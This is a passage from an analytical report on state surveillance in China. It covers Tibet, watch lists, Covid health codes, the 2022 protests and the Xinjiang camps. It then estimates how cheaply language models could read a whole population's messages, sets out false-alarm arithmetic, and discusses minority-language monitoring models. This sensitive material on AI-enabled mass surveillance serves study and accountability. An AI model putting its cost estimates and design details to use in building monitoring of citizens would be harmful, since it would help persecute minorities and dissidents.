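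Hypothesis B fits later events in Tibet less well. Zenz and Leibold found no reports of major unrest in the region after 2012, but the police kept adding to their tools. The Intercept (2022) reports that Human Rights Watch found records of police collecting DNA in Tibetan schools. One police department in Qinghai, a neighbouring province where many Tibetans live, posted a photograph of boys giving blood from their fingertips while officers stood by. *A Long Shadow* (2025), by the London monitoring group Tibet Watch, uses tender documents to show that state-owned Meiya Pico will supply the police college in Lhasa with a phone forensics laboratory and a system for training officers in hacking. The group's *Eyes Above the Plateau* (2026) reports that police are buying drones for places where Tibetans have protested, gathered to pray or tried to flee. The International Campaign for Tibet (2026),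 an advocacy group, calls Tibet a testing ground for such methods.

*Weaponising Big Data* (2024), produced by the research group Turquoise Roof with Tibet Watch, is the most detailed account of police software in Tibet. It describes the "Tibet Underworld Criminal Integrated Intelligence Application Platform", which pools the region's police databases much as the IJOP does in Xinjiang. The platform's official target is organised crime, but the authorities apply that label to peaceful support for the Dalai Lama's autonomy proposal and to campaigns for the Tibetan language. The researchers know the platform from tenders and have nothing like the week of IJOP results from southern Xinjiang in June 2017, so outsiders cannot say how many Tibetans it has flagged or what happened to them.

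Turquoise Roof also examined the National Anti-Fraud Centre app, which people all over China use. The Ministry of Public Security released it in 2021 to warn people about scams. To register, users have to scan their faces while holding up their identity cards, and the app can check what else is on the phone. In Han cities, people complained online that local officials had made them install it, and some said that police had questioned them after they looked at foreign financial news. Office workers in Shanghai don't pass police checkpoints on the way home, but a Tibetan from Golog, in Qinghai, had to install the app at one on the way home from school. Students found to have deleted it by the next checkpoint had to install it again.

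C4ADS, a research group in Washington, has tried to compare several regions by a single method. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026) examines government procurement records from Xinjiang, the Production and Construction Corps, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong, and concludes that "the same architecture of surveillance and control" supports Chinese rule in all of them. The records name many categories of people to watch. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) lists "untrustworthy persons", "persons who went abroad and did not return" and "11 types and 59 kinds of key persons". Another entry covers identifying "non-Han persons", with a separate alarm for them.

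The Five Poisons are the groups the party regards as threats to its existence. They include Uyghur and Tibetan separatists and democracy activists, but not Mongols. Kondi therefore takes the extent of surveillance in Inner Mongolia as a sign that the methods have spread beyond the party's declared enemies.

The study's headline number, 346,298, is the number of records C4ADS searched, not the number of surveillance contracts it found. (Tatlow and Feng's regional figures add up to 347,198.) Introvigne (2026) explains in *The Paper Trail of Repression* that the researchers drew up 165 terms, such as "facial recognition" and "big data", and flagged records that contained at least two. In Xinjiang this left 368 contracts out of 112,077 records, or about one in 300. Police bureaus were the named buyer in 55 of these contracts, or 15 per cent. That is hard to reconcile with Kondi's statement that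 police are the primary buyers, unless the other contracts are split among many agencies with only a few each.

The records also cover different years in different places. Those from Inner Mongolia start in December 2013, but those from Xinjiang only in September 2020, after the busiest years of the campaign. The larger number of records from Inner Mongolia is therefore no evidence that police watch people there more closely. C4ADS calls comparisons between regions "indicative rather than definitive" and warns that agencies may keep their most sensitive contracts off public websites.

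Even a complete set of contracts would show what agencies ordered but not how they used it, and it couldn't distinguish repression from routine police work. A subsidiary of the French company Thales earned more than $10 million in 2021 and 2023 by supplying Hong Kong's police with fingerprint and palm-print systems, which police forces in democracies also buy. The sale is troubling because of the security law that Beijing imposed on Hong Kong in 2020, but someone reading the contracts would have to learn about that law from another source.

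### How police watch the Han majority

The best evidence on surveillance equipment in the rest of the country comes from ChinaFile, an online magazine that studied some 76,000 procurement notices dated between 2004 and May 2020. In 2019, authorities in 998 counties, a third of the total, bought such equipment. Much of the spending was for Sharp Eyes, a national project that aimed to cover all "key public spaces" with cameras by the end of 2020.

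The study covers both Xiqiao, a fairly ordinary town of about 300,000 people in the southern province of Guangdong, and Shawan, a county in northern Xinjiang with a little over 200,000 people, nearly two-thirds of them Han. Shawan's planners wanted far more cameras for its size, 4,791 against about 1,400 in Xiqiao. But Xiqiao's officials sought 300 facial recognition cameras in 2019, about one for every 1,000 people, while Shawan's 2017 plan included only 70, or one for every 3,000. Xiqiao's officials meant to put theirs at the entrances of restaurants, grocery shops, kindergartens and cinemas, while Shawan's meant to put 50 of their 70 in mosques.

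Facial recognition was spreading quickly, so the two years between the plans may explain some of the gap. Still, the town in Guangdong wanted more of the advanced equipment per person than the county in Xinjiang, which aimed its supply at one religion.

Police elsewhere have also asked for software that resembles the IJOP. In 2017 police in a district of Harbin, in the north-east, wanted to combine the phone data, train tickets, hotel stays and bank transactions of people they were tracking, and to link anyone who had used the same hotel or internet café. Two counties in Gansu wanted a daily risk score for every person their cameras caught, with points for entering an area for the first time or for entering and not leaving. A party office in Hangzhou bought a system that could hold up to 999 separate blacklists. These details come from specifications, and ChinaFile found that the systems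 were poorly connected, so police might lose track of someone they were watching who crossed a county line.

Some of this equipment singles out Uyghurs far from Xinjiang. Tenders in Beijing and Guangxi were for cameras that could detect whether a person was Uyghur, and a county in Fujian wanted to monitor the places where Uyghurs lived. Inside Xinjiang, looking Han could help a person avoid a scan. ChinaFile's *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’* (2020) describes how Vera Zhou, a student at the University of Washington, would pretend to be a wealthy Han student who had forgotten her identity card and couldn't be bothered with scanners when she left her police precinct. One day in 2019 she forgot to pretend, put her card on the reader at a shopping mall and set off an alarm.

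The New York Times likewise found that the system in Xinjiang generally ignored the Han. Even so, Han residents told Zenz and Leibold that the security measures were ruining businesses and that many people wanted to leave. One source quoted a Han friend as saying that the Uyghurs finally had a hero in Chen, because he was driving the Han away.

Outside the border regions, the authorities concentrate on people they have already identified. In *The Sentinel State* (2024), Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, uses local yearbooks and police histories to explain how they do this. He described two watch lists in an interview with Behuniak (2024), *Professor Minxin Pei on his book “The Sentinel State”*.

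The police keep a list of "key populations". Most are drug users or former prisoners, who stay on the list for five years after their release. The list covers about 35 people in every 10,000, or roughly five million, and only about 3 per cent of them count as political threats. Local officials choose the people on a second list, of "key individuals", which is 15 to 50 per cent longer and much more political. It includes persistent petitioners, former soldiers, and followers of Falun Gong and unofficial churches. Their details go into a national database, and when one of them arrives in another city, the system alerts the police there.

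Together the lists would hold about 11 or 12 million people, though a simple sum counts anyone on both lists twice. The China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024) gives Pei's total as 7.3 to 12.7 million. Cheung (2024), in *Minxin Pei on China’s Surveillance State*, gives it as 0.76 to 0.91 per cent of the population, which would be 10.7 to 12.8 million. All of these figures are below 1 per cent of the population. In Konasheher County in 2018, the authorities had more than ten times that share of minority adults in custody.

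Informants do much of the surveillance. Pei estimates that ordinary informants, who report to local party bodies, make up 0.7 to 1.1 per cent of the population, or 9.8 to 15.4 million people, not counting those the police recruit themselves. But local reports suggest that about 60 per cent of them never report anything, and that only about 3 per cent of the information they supply concerns political enemies, while the rest is about society in general. Pei thinks the network is still useful to the party, because people who suspect a colleague is an informant find it hard to organise anything.

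Neighbourhood grid officers carry out visits and routine checks. A grid usually contains about 1,000 people, and its officer reports on everything in it through a phone app. Pei's *Grid Management* traces the idea to a district of Beijing in 2004. Tibet adopted it in 2012 and extended it even to monasteries. The duties vary a lot. Shanghai's rules require officers to inspect manhole covers, fire hydrants and rubbish bins, while Jiangsu's put more weight on following residents' movements. In one township in Ningxia, officers must visit at least ten households a week, report at least one incident, and call on drug users and petitioners weekly and on the most persistent petitioners daily. An officer whose poor work leads to a group protest faces a penalty.

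The official numbers of grid officers are large but probably inflated. *Grid Managers, the Moral Logic of Guan, and State–Society Dynamics in China* puts the planned national total at up to 1.4 million, but five provinces alone claimed nearly 1.2 million by 2020. In Dazhou, in Sichuan, only 3 per cent of grid officers were full-time paid staff. Pei concludes that most grids are probably neighbourhood committees under a new name.

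### What people think of being watched

Many people in China seem to accept surveillance, partly because most seldom notice it. In 2019 the Nandu Personal Information Protection Research Centre in Beijing surveyed people online about facial recognition in public places. About two-thirds agreed that it had made transport, campuses, shops and housing compounds safer, but 80 per cent worried about careless data security and 57 per cent about somebody tracking their whereabouts. The respondents chose to take part, so they don't represent the country, and their answers about safety and data leaks are weak evidence of what people think of the police watching petitioners.

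Even in a better sample, people who disapprove of surveillance would have good reason to be afraid of saying so. Political scientists sometimes get around this with a list experiment. Half the respondents see three harmless statements and say only how many they agree with. The other half see the same three plus a sensitive one. If the first group agrees with 1.9 statements on average and the second with 2.5, about 60 per cent of people must agree with the sensitive statement, though nobody has admitted to it individually.

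Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used list experiments in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024). More than 90 per cent of respondents said they supported the party when asked directly, but the list experiments put support between 50 and 70 per cent. The gap may not be the same for approval of cameras, which is a less dangerous subject, but the result suggests that high approval in any direct survey is best read as an upper limit on real approval.

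Censorship causes another problem that no survey technique can fix. People form their opinions of cameras from news about police catching thieves and finding lost children, and they rarely read that the same cameras help police intercept petitioners. Their approval may be sincere but still depend on not having heard about such cases.

### Health codes and the protests of 2022

The pandemic is the only time the party-state has controlled the daily movements of almost everyone. On 24 January 2020, a day after Wuhan went into lockdown, the National Health Commission told local governments to manage every community as a grid. Grid staff checked temperatures, traced contacts and recorded who came and went. They also delivered food and medicine.

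In February 2020 the eastern city of Hangzhou introduced a health code, and other places soon copied it. People registered with their identity number through Alipay or WeChat, two apps that nearly everyone already used. Software gave each person a coloured code based on their travel, their contacts with infected people, what they reported about their health and, later, their test results. A green code let them move around, while yellow or red generally meant a week or two of isolation. Guards checked the codes at stations, shops and housing compounds, and by 2022 many cities required a fresh negative test every two or three days to keep a green code.

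Han city-dwellers now lived under controls like those Alim faced in Xinjiang, where a change in a database could bar a man from a shopping mall from one day to the next. The purpose was very different. Officials could test for infection, and a red code led to quarantine rather than a camp. But a red code could restrict healthy people just as effectively.

In June 2022, officials in Henan province used Covid health codes against bank depositors. Four rural banks there had stopped letting customers withdraw their savings in April, and depositors from around the country began travelling to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money. Many found that their health codes had turned red, although they had not been near an outbreak. The city's disciplinary authorities later reported that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors. Of these, 871 had never entered Zhengzhou and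 had only scanned a venue code from the city that somebody had sent them.

The authorities punished five officials. The most senior, Feng Xianbin, was a deputy head of the city's Political and Legal Affairs Commission, the same kind of party body that manages the IJOP in Xinjiang. So the misuse was local, and it embarrassed the government enough that Feng lost his post. It is also the clearest example of officials using a tool they had built for one emergency to stop a protest by people with no connection to separatism, religion or dissent.

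On 24 November 2022 a fire in a block of flats in Urumqi killed ten people. Much of the city had been under lockdown for more than three months. Many people believed that barriers had trapped the residents and delayed the fire engines, though officials denied it. Crowds protested in Urumqi the next day, then in Shanghai, Beijing, Chengdu and Wuhan, and on dozens of campuses. Some protesters held up blank sheets of paper, and a few in Shanghai called for Xi to resign.

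The protesters in Urumqi seem to have been mostly Han. A Uyghur woman there told the Associated Press that Uyghurs were just as angry but did not dare to join, because Han could criticise the lockdown without being sent to a camp and Uyghurs could not. The protest is a rare case in which Han and Uyghurs had the same grievance in the same city, under the same police.

Pei told Cheung that the protests caught Beijing by surprise. They spread on a Saturday, when many officials were off duty, and the police in Shanghai had to wait for instructions. Pei also argues that the system has a deeper weakness because it monitors known threats and cannot foresee new ones. Most of the people who held up blank paper were probably not on a watchlist.

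The police were much more effective afterwards. They filled the streets where people had gathered and stopped passers-by to search their phones for foreign apps. They also rang or visited people who had been nearby, apparently after tracing their phones. Over the next few weeks they quietly detained some of the participants. Cao Zhixin, a book editor in Beijing, recorded a video in case she disappeared. Police took her away in December and released her on bail about four months later. Nobody knows how many others they held, but there is no sign that they detained relatives, neighbours and phone contacts in large numbers, as police did in Xinjiang.

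On 7 December the government dropped most of its testing, quarantine and health code rules. Six days later it switched off the app that tracked journeys between cities. This is the closest known case of public anger making the leadership give up a system of control it had defended for years. But a more infectious variant was already spreading despite the lockdowns, the economy was suffering, and officials had begun to loosen the rules on 11 November. The protests probably hastened a decision that the spread of the virus would have forced anyway.

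### Why Xinjiang was different

Better technology does not explain what happened in Xinjiang. Police in Guangdong, Harbin and Gansu ordered equipment similar to Xinjiang's, and officials in Zhengzhou could confine people using a system more widespread than Xinjiang's IJOP.

Differences in law also explain little of why Xinjiang is policed differently. Xinjiang has its own rules on "extremism", but the camps opened well before regional law authorised them, and no law allowed officials in Zhengzhou to turn a healthy depositor's code red. Legal rules matter more when the leadership wants to restrain officials, as it did when it punished Feng.

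Xinjiang does differ from the rest of China in staffing. Carrdus cites an estimate that Xinjiang had 478 police and other security staff per 100,000 people in 2017, against 212 nationally, and only Xinjiang and Tibet have the street-corner posts. A state could not have detained a million people without that many staff. But Tibet had a similar build-up and no camps on that scale, so the extra police made mass detention possible but were not enough to cause it. The staffing was also partly a result of what the leadership had already decided to do.

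The evidence best supports a difference in official intent between Xinjiang and the rest of China. ChinaFile's *Key Takeaways* also concludes that surveillance in Xinjiang is more invasive mainly because the authorities direct it at all members of particular ethnic and religious groups. Officials also described different threats. Planners in Shawan, in Xinjiang, wrote about hostile foreign forces, separatism and religious extremism, while those in Guangdong worried about strangers, petitioners and people who might "assemble illegally".

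This counts against the strong form of hypothesis A, in which the party supervises everyone as closely as it can. The party had the cameras and grid officers to treat Xiqiao much more like Shawan, and did not. Hypothesis C, forced assimilation, can't explain cameras outside kindergartens in Guangdong or red codes for savers in Henan. Hypothesis B fits best, if "threat" includes almost any group that might gather to complain. Most Han, then, are protected by not belonging to such a group, and that can change quickly. The Henan depositors were ordinary bank customers in March 2022, and by June officials were using a disease-control system to keep them at home.

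## What limited surveillance, and what new AI changes

Chinese police used to collect far more information than they could read. Large language models, which are AI systems trained on text, remove most of that limit because they can read, summarise and classify the material at very low cost. They also help to connect records and, increasingly, to understand minority languages. They do much less to reduce false alarms, and very little to stop officials from telling their superiors what they want to hear or to increase the number of people available to visit homes.

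### The cost of reading everyone's messages

Software could already search messages for banned words, but a person usually had to work out what a sentence meant. Suppose 13 million people, roughly the number of Turkic Muslims in Xinjiang, each send 50 text messages a day. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a short message might contain 20 of them.

- 13 million people × 50 messages = 650 million messages a day
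- 650 million messages × 20 tokens = 13 billion tokens a day
- 650 million messages ÷ 5,000 per reader = 130,000 readers

A person reading 5,000 messages in an eight-hour shift has less than six seconds for each. ASPI's report *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) found that 100 job advertisements for online censors usually offered 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month, or about $420 to $840. At those wages, 130,000 readers would cost $1.8 million to $3.6 million a day, not counting supervisors, offices or days off.

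AI companies charge by the token, and their prices vary widely, so the table assumes three round prices. The last column adds 200 tokens of instructions to every message, which is wasteful because many messages can share one set.

| Assumed price per million tokens | Messages alone, per day | With instructions for each message, per day |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $1,300 | $14,300 |
| $1 | $13,000 | $143,000 |
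| $10 | $130,000 | $1.43 million |

Even the most expensive combination costs less than the cheapest human readers. At $1 per million tokens, reading the messages alone would cost under $5 million a year, about 2 per cent of what the region budgeted in 2018 to feed camp inmates. The full cost would be somewhat higher, because Uyghur text usually breaks into more tokens than Chinese, the model's answers also cost money, and phone calls need transcribing first. Amodei's fear of a government that interprets everything people write is still realistic on cost, provided the government can obtain the messages.

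People still have to act on the results. If the model wrongly flags 1 per cent of messages, it raises 6.5 million false alarms a day, which about 1,300 people could check at the same pace as before. If officials then had to make one visit for every hundred of these messages, they would make 65,000 visits a day. Xinjiang could have managed that at the height of the campaign, when the government had paired 1.1 million officials with local people. Covering all 1.4 billion people in China would take about seven million visits a day, or five for each of the 1.4 million grid officers in the largest national plan. The township in Ningxia required visits to only ten households a week. Automated reading would therefore add most to surveillance in places that already have plenty of officials.

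### Records that don't connect and languages that models don't know

Poorly connected databases also limited what police could do, and Ryan and colleagues think combining data from different departments may be harder than collecting it. Language models can help with the technical part by reading scanned tables, matching different spellings of a name or summarising long files, but they can't make one agency hand its records to another.

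Pudong, a district of Shanghai, has gone further than most in connecting its systems. Its "City Brain", launched in 2018, tracks 150 measures of city life, from emergency calls to rubbish violations, and by 2021 it reportedly had at least 290,000 cameras. Townships and villages run smaller platforms under it. But Pudong began connecting these systems well before language models were useful for this work, and it has not announced how it uses language models now. This suggests that money and political pressure matter at least as much as better AI.

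Minority languages were a stronger barrier. China has about 12 million Uyghurs, six million Tibetans, six million Mongolians and 1.7 million Koreans, too few to give companies much reason to build expensive models for them. Ryan and colleagues found that DeepSeek and most other commercial Chinese models could not monitor these languages effectively.

The state is now paying for what the market did not supply. In 2023 the Ministry of Education set up a national laboratory at Minzu University of China, in Beijing, which develops models in all four languages. Its researchers analyse the text, pictures, emoticons and videos that people post. They say they want to build a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would follow topics, judge sentiment, warn officials early and help them decide what to do. They also want to apply the methods to countries along the Belt and Road, China's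 foreign infrastructure programme. These include Turkey and the Central Asian states, where more than a million Uyghur speakers live.

The platform is a research goal, and there is no public evidence that it is used to read Uyghurs' messages today. But ordinary products in these languages already exist. A government service platform in the border city of Khorgos uses DeepSeek and answers in Uyghur and Kazakh. In 2026 China launched DeepZang, a Tibetan-language AI platform that repeats the official line on religion and Tibet, according to the *Digital Rights Report* (2026), a bulletin from the group Human Rights in China. A model that can hold a conversation in Tibetan can probably also sort Tibetan messages, so the language barrier is likely to weaken quickly.

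### False alarms and obliging officials

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian imagine a system that is 99 per cent accurate and a population in which one person in 10,000 is a real threat. Among a million people, the system would catch 99 of the 100 threats but also flag about 10,000 harmless people, so only about one flagged person in a hundred would be dangerous. They conclude that no amount of processing power can change this.

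That goes too far. More computing can't make dangerous people more common, but a better model can make fewer mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 0.01 per cent of harmless people instead of 1 per cent, there would be about 100 false alarms alongside the 99 real threats. The harder problem is reaching that error rate, because there are so few attackers to learn from and people change their habits once they know what the police look for. Anastasopoulos and Lian are more convincing when they say that AI is good at confirming the identity of someone police already suspect and much worse at picking out an unknown person from millions.

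This limits the party-state less when it looks for unofficial prayer or phone calls abroad, which are far more common than bomb plots and easier to recognise. Current AI could reduce both missed cases and false alarms in those searches.

AI does less about officials who distort what they report. Officials have reason to hide a protest when their superiors want calm, and to exaggerate one when their superiors want vigilance. A model that reads the original records might expose some of this. Shanghai's prosecutors already face a similar check. If they disagree with the model's recommendation to prosecute, they have to give reasons and send an approval form to a more senior official.

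But a prosecutor who agrees with the model doesn't have to explain the decision, so the system that makes junior staff easier to supervise also gives them a reason to accept its mistakes. Officials who used to tell superiors what they wanted to hear can now repeat the computer's recommendation instead. According to Ryan and colleagues, early versions of the IJOP wrongly classified some people as high-risk, and police had orders to follow it without question.

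### AI in policing, courts and prisons

Ryan and colleagues studied the use of AI across the whole criminal justice system, relying mostly on Chinese media, tenders and official announcements. They warn that agencies have reason to exaggerate to look modern, and vendors to make sales, and that some of the reported capabilities may be little more than marketing.

Many police bureaus announced in 2025 that they had added DeepSeek to their systems. Police in Weiyuan County, Gansu, said their system could analyse suspects' movements and vehicles to help decide where to send officers. Ryan and colleagues think such uses are still at an early stage. Older kinds of AI have produced clearer results. In 2020 a police newspaper reported that Hangzhou's system had recognised a man in the street as a fugitive whose face the police already had, and that officers arrested him within 17 minutes.

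The best evidence about courts comes from Shanghai, where two academics got inside access to the "206 System" and studied data from 2018 to 2021. iFlyTek built the system, which police, prosecutors and judges share. It checks evidence and advises on arrest, bail and detention, using more than 50 variables, including a suspect's job, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants what the system recommended, but did not fully disclose its data, workings or accuracy.

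China's Supreme People's Court says that AI will only assist judges and never make rulings. This is limited comfort, because defendants had little chance of acquittal before AI arrived. Prosecutors reported just 418 acquittals nationwide in 2024. AI mostly adds speed. A newer system in Anhui province reportedly cuts the time prosecutors spend reviewing a case by 50 to 70 per cent. There is no evidence that Xinjiang used these systems to sentence people from the camps, but a government that wanted to imprison hundreds of thousands of people through the courts would find such tools useful.

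State media had counted more than 100 "smart prisons" by August 2023. At Panyu Prison in Guangzhou, a facial-recognition roll call flags prisoners who seem angry, and a psychologist then intervenes. Fujian's prison authority said in March 2025 that it was using DeepSeek to build profiles of inmates from their communications, family background and risk assessments. Such systems could replace some of the guards who watch screens, but not those who move prisoners or break up fights.

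More recent evidence comes from HRIC, which reports that Vanderbilt University researchers found documents from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells a commercial version of the country's internet filter. Geedge is developing AI tools that combine a person's internet activity, location and phone records to estimate their "political risk" before they have taken any public action. HRIC also describes a leaked police dashboard for tracking foreigners in Zhangjiakou, near Beijing. The dashboard seems to be a demonstration, but its records are real. Sophia Yan, a former China correspondent for The Telegraph, learned that it had logged her 78 times at one intersection and labelled her "trackable".

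AI companies sometimes learn of such plans through users' requests. In October 2025 OpenAI reported banning an account whose user, apparently connected to a Chinese government body, had asked ChatGPT for help with a proposal to monitor the travel of Uyghurs and other people considered high-risk. The request shows that someone wanted to build this system, but it isn't evidence that anyone did.

These examples are at very different stages:

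| System | Stage | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai's 206 System | Working | Two academics studied it from inside |
| Commercial censorship platforms | Working | Companies sell them and hire staff to run them |
| DeepSeek in police systems | Announced | Police statements with few details |
| Crowd alarms in Zhangjiang, a town in Pudong | Ordered | A 2023 tender that doesn't specify what would trigger an alarm |
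| Zhangjiakou's tracking of foreigners | Demonstration | A leaked dashboard with real records |
| Geedge's political risk profiles | In development | Company documents |
| Opinion monitoring in minority languages | Research goal | The laboratory's own website |

The systems that most resemble a stronger IJOP are in the lower half of the table. They are good evidence of what officials and companies are trying to do, but not of what police can do now.

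### Why censors still hire people

AI has already replaced more human work in censorship than in any other area. In September 2025 a live microphone picked up Xi and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and immortality. Nathan Law, a former Hong Kong legislator and democracy activist, recounts in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026) that when a WeChat user sent a colleague a joke about the conversation, the message vanished from the sender's phone and never reached the colleague.

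Chinese companies nevertheless keep recruiting human censors. In the 2025 job advertisements that Ryan and colleagues collected, employers ask for "political acumen" and a sense of which stories might become sensitive, and some also want staff who read Uyghur or Tibetan. Software screens content first, and people decide about satire, coded language and other doubtful cases. They also report the software's mistakes so that engineers can correct them. This helps automate their own jobs, and Ryan and colleagues expect companies to need fewer reviewers.

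The advertisements show that companies still needed people in 2025, but not how many, or whether the best models of late 2026 could do the same work. Understanding a pun is probably easier than guessing what the party will object to next week, because its limits change, often without announcement. A company may also want an employee to take responsibility when the guess is wrong.

Law adds that nobody knows whether AI has reduced the overall cost of keeping order. A Taiwanese institute estimated that China spent 1.33 trillion yuan on keeping order in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1.19 trillion. If most of the 1.33 trillion pays for police and local staff, making it cheaper to read surveillance data would save only a small part of the total.

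### Facial recognition and protest

The best quantitative evidence on whether such tools work is about facial recognition. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines 9,267 reports of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with government contracts from 2013 to 2019. It analyzes them by quarter and prefecture, the level of government between province and county.

They first asked whether unrest leads police to buy AI, and found that it does. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of variation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Police also bought more cameras. This fits hypothesis B, that control rises with the threat officials perceive.

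Measuring whether the AI then reduces unrest is harder. Police buy more of it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make AI look as if it caused protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather. They had a statistical program pick out the conditions, such as thunder and rain, that best predicted local unrest on days when people were also protesting elsewhere in China. Then they checked whether protest-friendly weather led to less unrest in places where police already had more AI. In simplified form, they estimated:

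unrest = a × (AI already bought) + b × (protest-friendly weather) + c × (weather × AI) + other factors

In the basic version, b is 0.92 and c is −0.23, with everything measured in standard deviations. In a prefecture with average police AI, a one-unit increase in protest-friendly weather raises unrest by 0.92. With one more unit of AI, the same increase raises unrest by 0.69, a quarter less. AI bought by schools, hospitals and other non-police bodies made no clear difference, which suggests that the result doesn't just reflect richer or better-run places.

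Beraja and colleagues also found that police forces hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and that a larger share of the recruits took desk jobs. This is direct evidence that AI can ease staff shortages, at least for patrols.

The estimate of AI's effect on unrest is not very precise, and in two of its four versions it passes only a loose test of statistical significance. The weather is random, but the amount of AI that police own is not, so some other feature of those police forces could explain part of the result. When Beraja and colleagues looked at AI and cameras together, the weather affected unrest even less, but unrest in average weather rose as police acquired more of both. The study can't show whether AI stopped protests by frightening people or by helping police arrest them. Beraja and colleagues say that China does not owe its political stability mainly to AI. Their data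 also end before language models became widely available.

### Arrests in place of welfare

In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2020), the political scientist Xu Xu argues that rulers who don't know which citizens hate them have to win broad goodwill with public services. Surveillance lets rulers find and arrest their most determined opponents, so they have less need to please everyone else.

Xu tested this with the Golden Shield Project, a national police system that began with population databases, identity checks and internet monitoring. In 2006 the Ministry of Public Security gave awards to about 40 prefectures for completing the first phase, and about 280 others finished later. Xu used difference-in-differences, comparing how spending changed in the two groups. If spending in both would otherwise have changed in the same way, any gap that opens after completion is the effect of the system.

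Counties in the early group spent 11.6 per cent more on public security than the comparison predicted, or 3.6 per cent more by a stricter method. Each also spent about 31 million yuan less on welfare than expected. Their welfare spending still grew, but more slowly than in other counties.

The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. Xu matched these counties with a database of known political prisoners. The pilots had about 0.1 more prisoners per county per year, compared with an average of 0.13, so known political arrests nearly doubled. The result holds even when Tibet, Xinjiang and Beijing are excluded.

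The evidence on prisoners is stronger than the evidence on welfare. The spending data cover only two years after the first phase, and the ministry chose the early group for good police work, so those counties may already have had keener police. Some of Xu's other measures of public services are odd, such as cotton and grain production, which fell behind in the camera counties perhaps only because they were turning into cities. Even the difference in prisoner numbers had mostly disappeared by 2017. Xu suggests that police may have run out of dissidents to arrest or that dissidents may have learned to hide, but could not test either explanation.

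Xu's theory describes stable dictatorships that prefer to single out a few opponents, which matches how police treat most Han. It doesn't fit Xinjiang, where the party-state had more data than ever and used it to detain people in huge numbers. Better information makes targeted repression possible, but a government that distrusts a whole people can also use it to find more of them to detain.

### Whether fear misleads the machine

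Some political scientists expect AI to harm dictators by confirming what they already believe. In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), the best-known version of this argument, Farrell, Newman and Wallace warn that AI can undermine autocratic regimes by "reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies" (quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*). A ruler who relied on such a system might not notice a crisis until people were protesting.

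Frightened people censor themselves and pretend to agree, so their data contain few examples of real dissent, and an AI trained on those data learns little about it. Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, has tested part of this mechanism. He scored ten million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, with a company's model for detecting sensitive content, according to Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023). The AI became less accurate as earlier censorship and repression increased, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023).

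Yang, in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, adds that more data or computing power would not solve the problem. Posts from freer countries may be of limited help. Law points out that people inside China use different slang and codes, and that in simulations, foreign data could not make up for the bias. Yet according to the summary of another essay by Yang, in Journal of Democracy's *Eddie Yang*, autocracies have the advantage because they can take good data from democracies, while democracies absorb data tainted by repression.

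The problem is probably smaller for today's language models than for the model Yang tested. They learn from enormous amounts of text, including foreign and older writing, and a censor can explain a new code word to them in a sentence instead of collecting thousands of examples. China handicaps its public models through a national standard under which providers should exclude any source in which more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or undesirable. But police could train their own model on that material.

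But no model can detect an opinion that people keep entirely to themselves. An AI that learned from what people openly say would tend to overstate support for the party, as direct surveys do. It would also have had trouble predicting the blank-paper protests of November 2022. Farrell and colleagues are probably right that AI could leave a ruler overconfident about questions such as how unpopular a lockdown has become.

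The IJOP relied heavily on records of what people did, which are harder to fake than opinions. Its errors tended to put more people under suspicion, because officials investigated the person instead of doubting the data. Poor information may make an AI-assisted government less stable, but in Xinjiang it did not make the government more lenient.

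## Whether repression eased after the camps closed

After 2019 the party-state imprisoned far fewer people in Xinjiang and removed many of the checkpoints. But it did not pardon the hundreds of thousands already in prison, and it expanded the boarding schools and labour programmes that take Uyghurs away from home. These years are the best available test of the claim that rulers repress less once they feel secure, because Beijing itself said that the attacks had stopped and that the "trainees" in the camps had graduated.

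The test is fair only if the leaders felt safer, and some evidence suggests they expected to. Human Rights Watch's *China Xinjiang official figures reveal higher prisoner count* (2022) quotes a timetable from policy documents of early 2018. Counting from 2017, it set goals of stability within one year, consolidation in the second, normality in the third and "overall stability" in five. In December 2021 Ma Xingrui, who had experience governing rich coastal areas, replaced Chen Quanguo as regional party secretary. Xi visited the following July and said that Xinjiang should keep a firm grip on stability but also "move towards prosperity".

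Nathan Ruser, who helped map the camps for ASPI, told SBS News in June 2026 that officials had once seen everyone as a threat and now "think they've tamed that threat" (*Satellite imagery reveals 'one of the largest detention campaigns since WWII'*). Ruser infers this from changes in the buildings, so his claim is weaker evidence than an internal speech would be.

### What the authorities relaxed

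Most of the camps had shut by late 2019, and the Xinjiang Victims Database has documented more than 1,000 people who came out of them. Associated Press reporters who visited the region twice found that officials had removed much of the most visible security, including razor wire around public buildings (PBS News, *U.S. Holocaust Museum report shows China increasing Uyghur repression*, 2021). A February 2025 study by the historian Rian Thum for the US Holocaust Memorial Museum also found fewer checkpoints and less visible surveillance.

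The largest measurable change is the fall in new prosecutions. Prosecutors charged 215,823 people in 2017, 48,258 in 2020 and 37,819 in 2022, which is 82 per cent below the peak but still two-thirds above the 22,751 charged in 2012. Most of the fall came while Chen was still in charge, so the change of regional secretary can't explain it. Part of the reason may be that police were running out of people to arrest, since nearly one resident in twenty was already in prison in some southern townships. But officials had filled earlier quotas with drunks and brawlers, and could have kept doing so.

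Contact with relatives abroad has improved much less. Human Rights Watch reports that the authorities let selected Uyghurs living overseas make restricted visits, and that some were pressured to inform on activists. Many others still can't reach their families. By August 2025, Amnesty International knew of at least 12 releases among the 126 detainees whose cases it had publicised.

### Surveillance behind the scenes

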